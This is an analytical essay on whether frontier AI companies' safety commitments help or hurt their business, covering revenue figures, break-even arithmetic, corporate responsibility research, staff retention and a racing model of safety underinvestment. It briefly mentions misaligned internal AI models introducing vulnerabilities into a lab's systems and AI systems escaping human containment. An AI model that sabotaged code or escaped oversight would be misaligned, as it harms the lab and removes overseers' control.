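# Safety commitments and profit at frontier AI companies

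## The question and how to measure an answer

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok), which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. They have made safety commitments, which are public promises to limit what they develop, release or sell in order to reduce harm to others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 AI companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Most such measures are still voluntary. The labs make these promises while competing for the same customers, staff and capital, and observers disagree about whether the promises help the business, hurt it or are only for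 show.

The labs' AI revenue comes mostly from selling access to models. Businesses usually pay by the amount of text that goes in and out, individuals and offices buy subscriptions, and governments sign contracts. The mix varies widely. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business clients, according to the consultancy Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI, by contrast, has a very large consumer business in ChatGPT. Google and Meta can also draw on advertising profits.

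AI companies' sales do not reliably cover their costs. OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that it was still far from profit. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third on revenue of $17.0 billion. These figures come from the amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, as described by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all for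 computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Even Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI construction, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Labs with bills like these depend on outside investors, so a promise that unsettles investors can cost a lab money even if no customer minds it.

### Four kinds of commitment

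Safety commitments differ in what the company gives up, and it helps to sort them that way.

1. Refused customers or uses. The company declines to sell to someone, or sells under a usage restriction, a contract term that forbids certain uses. Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons is the best-known case. What the company gives up is a sale.
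2. Delayed or gated releases. The company holds a model back until safeguards are ready, or offers it only to approved customers. Anthropic's original safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, stated that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models outran their safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on that policy, points out that the same document let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. The company gives up time, and perhaps its lead.
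3. Safeguards inside products. The company sells the model but trains it to refuse some requests, or adds filters and monitoring. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The cost is engineering and computing, plus any legitimate customers whom the safeguards annoy.
4. Spending on safety research. The company pays researchers, and gives them computing power that could have gone into a product.

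The four categories overlap. One safety framework can contain all of them, and research into making a model follow instructions reliably may also make the model easier to sell. The categories still matter for measurement because a company's accounts record spending on research and safeguards, but not the revenue lost from a contract it never signed.

### Whose money pays for it

Economists' older name for this sort of behaviour is corporate social responsibility (CSR), which means company action for the benefit of others that goes beyond what the law requires. The usual argument for it starts from externalities, which are costs or benefits of a company's action that fall on others and so are missing from its profit. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage. Very large harms are an extreme case, since a company can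 lose no more than it has, and everyone else bears whatever the company and its insurers can't pay for. Anthropic told prospective investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The usual argument against corporate social responsibility (CSR) starts from shareholder primacy, the view that managers should serve the owners' financial interest within the law. On this view, a manager who turns down lawful, profitable business for moral reasons is giving away the owners' money. Whether this objection applies to a safety commitment depends on the kind of CSR involved. Bénabou and Tirole (2009) distinguish three meanings of the term.

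Managers often chase this year's results at the expense of later ones, and a company that behaves well may simply be correcting for that. A lab that keeps a risky feature off the market because a scandal would cost more than the feature earns is maximising profit over a longer period. This is consistent with shareholder primacy, which arguably requires it.

Another is delegated good behaviour. Some shareholders, customers and employees want to do good and will accept a lower return, a higher price or a smaller salary for it. Often they cannot do it themselves, so the company acts on their behalf. An individual customer, for example, cannot make a model safer but can buy from a company that tries to. The company's profit may or may not fall as a result. If it falls because shareholders prefer it that way, the company has not taken anything from them.

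The third is philanthropy that insiders start. Managers or directors use the company's money to pursue their own values, though the owners don't want this and the business gets no return. Only this one of the three sacrifices profit against the owners' wishes.

The same act can fall under any of these headings. A lab that refuses a weapons contract might expect to gain from it, might be doing what its staff and investors want, or might be indulging its chief executive, and outsiders can't tell which. Whether investors have consented is especially unclear at Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to balance shareholders' money against other interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out that duty on the cover page, so anyone buying the shares has had notice, and it would be odd to call a later sacrifice a betrayal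 of those buyers. But investors can only consent to a sacrifice if they have some idea of its size, and Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the company, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing downplays Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Axios raised the possibility that some investors would discount the stock because of the legal form. If they did, the loss would fall on those who held shares when the discount appeared, since later buyers would pay a lower price in exchange for the risk.

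### The accounting

The commercial effect of a commitment is a sum of gains and losses:

commercial effect = (trust + staff + capital + avoided incidents) − (lost sales + delay + direct cost)

Each term is the difference from what would have happened without the commitment (the counterfactual). The gains are extra customers who trust the company, employees who join or stay because of the promise, better terms from investors, and avoided lawsuits or disasters. Any of the first three can also be negative, for example if investors dislike the promise. Governments may dislike it too. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlights Anthropic's warning that its safety positions could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". The losses from such action would extend well beyond the sales a company turned down.

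Staffing shows why the counterfactual needs care. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that Anthropic told investors many employees joined for its safety mission and might lose morale or leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. A company that has hired people on the strength of a promise risks demoralizing or losing them if it drops the promise, so keeping it can be profitable even if making it was not.

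The cost of delay is the hardest to estimate because it depends on whether customers wait, which only postpones the revenue, or switch permanently to a rival. The company's computing costs stay the same in either case. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported from a September draft of the prospectus that Anthropic largely cannot cancel its computing commitments, which makes an idle month more expensive than it would be for a company that could return the machines.

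Lost sales are easier. The following case is illustrative and describes no real contract. A lab with $40 billion of yearly revenue from its other customers refuses a contract worth $200 million a year. Half of that revenue would have been profit, so the refusal costs $100 million. To earn the $100 million back at the same 50% margin, the lab needs $200 million of extra sales elsewhere. That is 0.5% of $40 billion. In general:

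break-even rise in other sales = (refused revenue × its margin) ÷ (other revenue × its margin)

"Margin" here means what remains of an extra dollar of sales after the cost of serving that customer. It differs from the company's overall profit margin, which can be negative even when each extra sale makes money. If the contract and the lab's other sales have the same margin, the margins cancel, and only the size of the contract relative to those other sales matters. If the other sales earned only 25%, they would have to rise by 1% to make up for refusing the contract. A refusal can also reduce other sales. A 0.5% drop would cost the lab another $100 million, for $200 million in all.

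A half-percent rise in other revenue is enough to offset a refused contract only when the contract is small next to the company. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, by Nolan's account of the prospectus. To offset refusing an average one of those five, Anthropic would need to raise its other revenue by a little over 5%. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. Shutting all of them out from the start would have put at risk ten or more times the share of sales in the illustrative case, although some would presumably have changed what they were doing and stayed.

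Growth raises the break-even only if the refused customer's spending would have grown faster than the lab's other business. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900% for Anthropic, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times what they had a year before. A refused $200 million contract might therefore have become much bigger, but if it would have grown only as fast as the rest, the break-even stays at 0.5%.

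These calculations leave out the externality, which is the harm a commitment prevents to people outside the company's accounts. A commitment can therefore be worth making even if it loses money. It can also make money without preventing any harm, for instance if a refused customer buys a similar model from a competitor and does the same thing with it. Whether a commitment is profitable is therefore poor evidence of whether it works as a safety measure.

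### Why the effect is hard to see

There are only about five frontier labs, and no two of them differ only in their safety commitments. Anthropic has made safety more central to its public identity than OpenAI has, and it had about $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. But Axios attributed Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, which a company could have without any safety commitments, so the gap may not be due to customers rewarding caution.

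Comparing one lab with its own past works no better, because growth hides other effects. Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Any promise the company made in those years came just before a huge rise in sales. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, revenue grew by 47%, or roughly 0.4% a day. The 0.5% gain that would pay for the refusal in the illustrative case is a little more than one day's growth, which is too small to detect in quarterly totals.

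Model quality changes at the same time. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second and then 47% to the third. Someone who knew about Anthropic's February dispute with the Pentagon could take the 144% as proof that the refusal helped revenue, or the 47% as proof that it hurt. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and an impressive rival model from OpenAI, and notes that some people argued usage dips in summer anyway. That explanation may well be right, but it is one commentator's judgement, and the revenue totals fit the competing explanations about equally well.

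The labs and backers who supply the figures also have a stake in how they look. Many of these figures are for run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. In late September 2026, media reports put OpenAI's run-rate revenue at $70 billion. Within two weeks, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* traced the higher figure to information given to investors and the lower one to documents that the Financial Times had seen. The error was 40% of the true figure, about eighty times the effect in the illustrative case.

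Profit is just as hard to measure, even from an official filing. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion. Most of the net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. The adjusted figure excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. All three figures are correct, so a writer could choose one to show that a safety-minded company is thriving or another to show that it is losing large sums.

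A prospectus is still better evidence than a leak, because securities law penalises false statements in it. Its warnings need more caution than its accounts, because lawyers write risk factors partly to protect the company from later lawsuits and so list nearly everything that might go wrong. Anthropic warned that customers might delay or forgo purchases over the Pentagon dispute, but did not estimate the possible cost. Narrower evidence is more useful, such as a cancelled contract with a known value, a comparison between customers who faced a restriction and similar customers who did not, or measurements of a product just before and just after a safeguard was added.

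## The case that safety commitments are good business

Revenue totals are too noisy to show whether safety commitments pay, so people who think they do rely on argument and narrower evidence. The best known are Anthropic's leaders. When an interviewer at Stanford's business school asked Daniela Amodei, the company's president, whether safety and revenue were in tension, she replied, "It's actually really good for business to be safe," according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). She had made the same case months earlier in WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* (2025). She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' limits and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) to a carmaker publishing crash tests. The footage may shock buyers, but learning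 that the maker then improved the car gives them a reason to choose it.

In an interview for *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, spoke of "synergies" between safety research and products that businesses want. Alignment researchers try to make a model follow human intentions and instructions, and interpretability researchers try to work out why it gives the answers it does. Both kinds of research are useful to a bank that wants to hand work to a model.

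The Amodeis also hope their success will change how other labs behave, an effect they call a "race to the top". They want to show that a careful company can succeed commercially and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", as an Anthropic spokesperson put it in Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Dario Amodei contrasts this with a race to the bottom, in which companies release products as fast as they can without minding the risks (Fortune, 2025).

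The argument comes down to five premises:

1. Customers. Work that makes a model safer also makes it more reliable, and business buyers will choose such a model or pay more for it.
2. Staff. Some of the scarce people who can build frontier models care about safety, so a lab with believable commitments can hire and keep them without offering the highest pay.
3. Capital. Some investors prefer a responsible company, or think a cautious one is less likely to collapse, and supply money on better terms.
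4. Avoided incidents. Safeguards prevent disasters that would cost the company lawsuits, customers and political goodwill.
5. Imitation. Rivals see the careful company doing well and adopt similar commitments.

A lab could profit from its safety commitments through their effect on staff alone, even if customers didn't care about them. Rivals have little commercial reason to copy a commitment that loses money, so imitation depends on benefits like these.

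Michael Froman, interviewing Dario Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, raised the cynic's view that "mission first" is all marketing. If safety is good for business, a lab that cared only about money would make many of the same promises, so the promises alone don't show what its leaders want.

### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have spent decades asking whether ordinary companies profit from corporate social responsibility. Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh combined 251 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.13 between companies' social and financial performance, with a median of 0.09. The average correlation corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in financial performance. The link was even weaker in the 106 studies from the most recent decade. Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *Does it pay to be good?* (2012), a research brief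 about the meta-analysis, carried the headline "It doesn't hurt and it just might help". A later paper, *Evidence on Social and Financial Performance*, describes reviews of this literature as inconclusive.

Even a reliable correlation would not show that good works increase profits. Profitable companies can afford good works, and a talented chief executive may run both the business and its social programmes well. The same problem arises with frontier labs, since a company with booming sales can turn down a contract more easily than one short of money.

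Flammer (2013), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (published in *Management Science* in 2015), addressed this problem by studying close shareholder votes on CSR proposals at the annual meetings of listed US companies. Researchers can't assign CSR policies to companies at random, but a company where a proposal wins 50.1% of the vote should be much like one where a similar proposal wins 49.9%. If the companies then fare differently, the proposal's passing is the likely cause.

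Flammer collected 2,729 proposals on social and environmental matters that came to a vote between 1997 and 2012. In simplified form, the comparison was:

outcome = β × pass + smooth curve in the vote share + error

Here "pass" is 1 if the proposal reached the required majority and 0 if it didn't. Flammer fitted the curve separately on each side of the threshold to account for any gradual relationship between shareholder support and company performance. β, the jump at the threshold, measures the effect of passing.

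On the day of the meeting, companies where a proposal narrowly passed had an abnormal return (the part of a share's return that market movements don't explain) 0.92 percentage points higher than those where one narrowly failed. The votes don't bind management, and Flammer found that proposals had a 52% chance of being implemented. Dividing 0.92 by 0.52 gives an estimated gain of about 1.77% of shareholder value from implementing a proposal. Companies where a proposal narrowly passed also had better operating results in later years, with higher labour productivity and faster sales growth. Flammer took this as a sign that CSR makes employees more satisfied and attracts customers who respond to it, which are two of the channels in Anthropic's argument.

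This is much better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, though it relies on a small and unusual group of votes. About three quarters of the proposals won less than 20% support. Only 61 came within five percentage points of the threshold, and 122 came within ten.

Neither result measures what a frontier lab gains from caution. The meta-analysis averages over many kinds of company and good behaviour, and the effect of a lab's commitments could easily be far from that average. Flammer's estimate applies to proposals that about half the voting shareholders supported, such as non-discrimination policies or cuts in carbon dioxide emissions. Frontier labs' leaders often choose commitments themselves, and these can cost far more than a non-discrimination policy, which seldom requires a company to hold back its best product for months while a competitor sells a similar one.

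Two of Flammer's secondary results are still suggestive. The gains were larger at companies that had done little CSR before, so each further initiative probably adds less. If AI works the same way, a lab with few safeguards would gain more from its first serious measures than Anthropic would from its next. The gains were also larger in industries with strong norms of responsibility, where customers and business partners are presumably more attentive. Safety might therefore become more profitable as buyers of AI learn what to ask for.

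### What business customers pay for

Some buyers seem to choose Claude because they think it is safe. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's clients, especially those in finance and health care, pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that independent public safety benchmarks supported their view. Johnston isn't a neutral witness, since Salesforce is an Anthropic partner, but he was describing demand from clients that affected a business decision.

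Broader figures show that Anthropic is doing well, but not why. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, published a survey in which Anthropic had about a third of the business market in 2025, against 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputed the numbers, pointing out that it had more than a million business customers, while Anthropic claimed more than 300,000. Data that the two companies gave to their investors also put Anthropic ahead, but by a smaller margin, with $3.1 billion in revenue from selling model access to software developers, against $2.9 billion for OpenAI.

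Kahn himself judged that Claude won business customers largely because it did their work better, especially programming. The design company Figma used OpenAI's models for many of its early AI features, then picked Claude for a tool that builds working apps because its code was "consistently impressive". Novo Nordisk, a drug maker, evaluated many models and built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to 10 or 15 minutes. Although Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, it switched to Claude for spreadsheet and presentation work that Claude handled better. Amazon also helped Anthropic by making Claude easily available to its cloud customers. In Kahn's account, none of these companies gave Anthropic's safety commitments as the reason for choosing Claude.

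Business customers were paying more for Claude even though rival models were considerably cheaper. Kahn says they will pay for even a slight advantage in accuracy on essential tasks, but warns that the premium could fade as models become more alike. If customers kept paying more for Claude after a cheaper rival had matched its accuracy, trust would be a more plausible explanation than it is now.

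The third quarter of 2026 came somewhat close to such a test, and the result did not favor the trust explanation. Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter despite its reputation for safety. The problems Mowshowitz lists include customers' dislike of several models and the way Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, retained data. Individual users may respond more to principle. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*.

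A choice experiment can separate customers' reasons for choosing a model. Market shares can't, because every customer buys accuracy, security, price and reputation together. The researcher shows buyers pairs of hypothetical models that differ in price, error rate, data protection and safeguards against misuse, and asks which they would buy. From many such choices, the researcher can estimate how much extra buyers would pay for each feature. For the business case, the important estimate is how much extra they would pay for safeguards against misuse when the error rate and data protection stay the same.

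### Protecting the buyer and protecting strangers

Different safety features protect different people, so a buyer that cares only about its own interests would value some much more than others. The ratings here are a judgement about incentives, not survey results.

| What the lab provides | Who suffers without it | A selfish buyer's reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| A model that invents few facts | The buyer | Strong |
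| Protection of the buyer's secrets | The buyer | Strong |
| No abusive replies to the buyer's customers | Those customers, and the buyer's reputation | Fairly strong |
| Refusal to help make biological weapons | Mostly strangers | Weak |
| A delayed release, so that others can fix their software first | Mostly strangers | Often negative, because the buyer has to wait |

When Anthropic's leaders explain why safety attracts customers, they mostly talk about features that protect the buyer. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Dario Amodei said that many early customers were businesses that cared that the model didn't behave unpredictably or make up facts. Kate Jensen, who ran Anthropic's operations in the Americas, told Kahn that customers want to know "Does the model do what you asked it to do?", a test that a model could pass even while helping a terrorist.

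Daniela Amodei acknowledged the conflict at Stanford, shortly after Anthropic delayed its most capable model over cybersecurity concerns. She said it is uncomfortable to tell a customer who wants the technology quickly that releasing it would be irresponsible until people have finished patching their software. Customers who run vulnerable software gain from such a delay, but most of the benefit goes to people who will never pay Anthropic.

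The business case holds up partly because the same engineering can protect both customers and the public. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI, and uses separate models to screen prompts and outputs for attempts to get round the rules. Kahn reports that many business customers think these measures make Claude harder to push into bad behaviour, such as revealing company secrets or giving instructions for a bioweapon. A customer who pays to protect its secrets may therefore help fund a defence against bioweapons, even if it doesn't care about that defence. Some customers presumably do care, and others would be embarrassed to buy from a lab whose model had helped in an attack.

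But buyers' self-interest supports this shared engineering only as far as it is useful to them, and any protection beyond that needs support from someone else. Labs may also face pressure to loosen safeguards that get in customers' way. In September 2026 Anthropic was trying to loosen some of the safeguards from the first release of its Mythos and Fable models, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) presented this as a commercially friendly move. If so, customers were probably not glad to pay for those safeguards, since Anthropic would otherwise have had little commercial reason to loosen them.

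Investors get a similarly partial view of safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the prospectus contained little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second prospectus to cover them. The emphasis is unsurprising, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. But it means a company can discuss safety sincerely and at great length while mostly describing risks to itself.

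### Incidents and investors

Harm to strangers can still cost the company money, through courts, regulators or lost trust. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue that year, to settle a dispute with authors over pirated books, and Kahn wrote that losing in court might have bankrupted it. The case concerned copyright, not dangerous models, but it shows how much one avoidable decision can cost a young company.

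Anthropic also has a direct interest in how the models it uses internally behave. These models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The prospectus warned, as Nolan reported, that misaligned behaviour in this work could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems or into the training of later models. Anthropic would bear much of that damage, so even a purely selfish lab should pay for some alignment research.

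Self-interest gives weaker protection against disasters too big for the company to pay for. A careful lab may also suffer for a careless rival's accident if customers and regulators turn against the whole industry. It therefore has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful, but its own safeguards can't prevent their accidents.

Talking about danger can also put customers off. Dario Amodei has credited Anthropic's safety-first positioning with assuring corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. Fortune (2026) reported this in an August article that also suggested his constant talk of risk might be part of the problem. Safety warnings may reassure a buyer who has already decided to use AI, but someone unsure whether to use it at all might hear the same warnings and not buy from any company.

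The evidence that safety commitments help companies raise capital is thinner. *Evidence on Social and Financial Performance* cites a 2019 estimate that funds which screen investments for sustainability, responsibility or social impact held more than $30 trillion, almost 30% of all professionally managed assets. The estimate doesn't show that those funds reward AI safety in particular. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its October 2026 filing, according to Mowshowitz, so its commitments have not prevented it from raising money. But its revenue had grown about twelvefold in 2025, and growth that fast could attract investors to a company with almost any principles.

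### Whether the mission keeps staff

Daniela Amodei told WIRED that Anthropic's commitment to ethical AI helped it retain talent, because new recruits find its mission and values genuine. The most commonly cited figures on this come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers across the technology industry. Of the employees Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Engineers also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic at eight times the rate at which they moved the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the difference was nearly elevenfold, again in Anthropic's favour.

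Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind in retention is tiny. Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, by Kahn's account, so it probably hired no more than a couple of hundred people in the period SignalFire studied, and two percent of 200 is four people. The 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to put down to chance. But labs had also been using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements to keep researchers, as Fortune (2025) noted, so people may stay at a lab for reasons that have little to do with its values. SignalFire's researchers found the scale of the movement striking, but thought some of it was to be expected, since Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

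Newer figures look even better for Anthropic. According to data from the firm Zeki published by Fortune (2026), Anthropic hired 22 research and advanced-engineering staff in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

A company's ratio of arrivals to departures depends heavily on how fast it is growing. If two labs of equal size each lose 50 researchers a year, and one hires 1,100 while the other hires 100, their ratios are 22 and 2, even though their researchers are equally likely to leave. Anthropic grew from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to more than 5,000 in November 2026, so it would have had a high ratio even with ordinary departure rates.

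Pay could provide stronger evidence, since people who value a mission should accept less money to work on it. TechRepublic reported that Dario Amodei was unwilling to match the enormous salaries Meta was offering, yet Anthropic kept most of its people. This is probably the best evidence for the staff premise, but salaries don't include shares. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in late 2025 to about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, more than ninefold before allowing for new shares. An August article in Fortune (2026) discussed the possibility that the listing would make employees millionaires. The retention figures don't show whether people stayed for the mission or for the shares.

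Prominent researchers have gone to other labs too. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Google lost two in July 2026, when John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI.

Employees who join for safety are also the ones most likely to notice when a company falls short. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September 2026 over safety concerns. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious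 culture as it grew. These five people are a small sample and may be unhappy with the company, but rapid hiring would make the problem likely at any company that started as a group with a shared cause.

### Whether rivals copy

Anthropic openly shares some of its safety research, which Dario Amodei regards as a public good. It also published the first responsible scaling policy, aiming to set an example for other companies, and others then published their own safety frameworks. The order of events fits the idea of a race to the top, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators on all the labs could have produced similar documents. A California law now requires developers of powerful models to disclose what they are doing to avert potentially catastrophic risks, and it would require this even if Anthropic had never existed. But Anthropic endorsed the law, so it may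 have influenced its rivals through politics as well as by example.

Publishing a framework is also much cheaper than holding back a product. OpenAI limited the release of its Astra model in 2026, some months after Anthropic had delayed its own most capable model, which is closer to what the race to the top requires. But OpenAI had its own reasons. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, wrote at the time that a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was probably only the beginning of AI systems escaping human containment. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or both companies may have been responding to similar dangers.

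An earlier act of restraint had no such effect. In 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude but chose to keep testing it internally, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Dario Amodei told TIME that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". The race to the top relies on a careful company being visibly successful, and Anthropic then had no commercial success for others to copy, so the episode doesn't refute the idea.

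If rivals copied Anthropic's safeguards to gain the same commercial advantage, that advantage would also shrink. Once every car passes the crash test, no carmaker wins customers by passing. Anthropic could welcome that outcome for safety reasons, but it would lose a selling point. Customers' preferences will also affect which safeguards spread. Daniela Amodei told WIRED that Anthropic's products set something like minimum safety standards for the market, because customers who know that one model invents fewer facts and produces less harmful content won't choose a competitor that scores worse. This competition gives rivals a strong reason to match Claude's accuracy and data security, but a much weaker one to match a release delay that mainly protects people who aren't customers.

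## The case that competition punishes caution

A lab that delays a release to protect people other than its customers earns little from those customers for the delay, and a rival may overtake it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that this pressure could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would like. Testing a system takes time and money that could have been used to finish it sooner. If finishing first is worth more than finishing second, a company that cuts its testing gains on its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Once all of them have done so, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but their products are more dangerous.

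Economists call this a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if they all held back, yet each expects to do better by pressing on. Such problems can benefit the public, as when a price war lowers companies' profits but gives customers cheaper goods. Cutting safety is different because much of the harm falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

A lab gains more by hurrying if it would have to pay for less of the harm it might cause. For example, a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which makes the expected damage $10 billion. But the company can lose only the $1 trillion it has, because limited liability stops victims from pursuing its shareholders for the rest, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would refuse to pay $2 billion for a safeguard that removed the risk,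 even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected damage.

Insurance could narrow this gap. An insurer that covered all the damage would charge the company for the risk and lower the premium if the company bought the safeguard. But insurers may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophe, as Nolan reported from Anthropic's prospectus, and nobody charges the company for the risk of damage beyond what insurers will cover.

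*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what society might want to spend, based on what people will pay to avoid other dangers. By this measure, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk made sense, even without counting future generations. For the United States that is roughly $300 billion, nearly three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at their third-quarter 2026 rates. Labs would not have to provide all of it, but no lab has a commercial reason to spend on anything like that scale.

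### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the argument. Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

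A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Between companies, e would be high if the winner took the whole market and lower if the losers could still make good profits.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × se/μ. Against this, the team wins 1/n of the time, where n is the number of teams, and its AI is then more likely to fail by ε. The cost is therefore ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

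s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team would gain by changing its choice alone. When μ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if there are two teams and 0.2 if there are five. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

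Knowing more makes matters worse. These are the probabilities of disaster that the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give when μ and e are both 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

When capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it has to cut them when a rival is close. In this model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capabilities, including their own. Whether it is safer for each team to know only its own capability or for all capabilities to be public depends on enmity (e), which measures how much each team dislikes losing to another. If e falls to 0.5, the risk of disaster with two teams is zero when neither knows any capabilities, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when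 capabilities are public.

Adding teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that take safety risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. At μ = 1, where skill matters less, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

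Lower enmity reduces the danger in all three cases, and some safety commitments could lower it. In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work) before OpenAI did. A lab that expected to share in a rival's success would have less reason to take risks to win.

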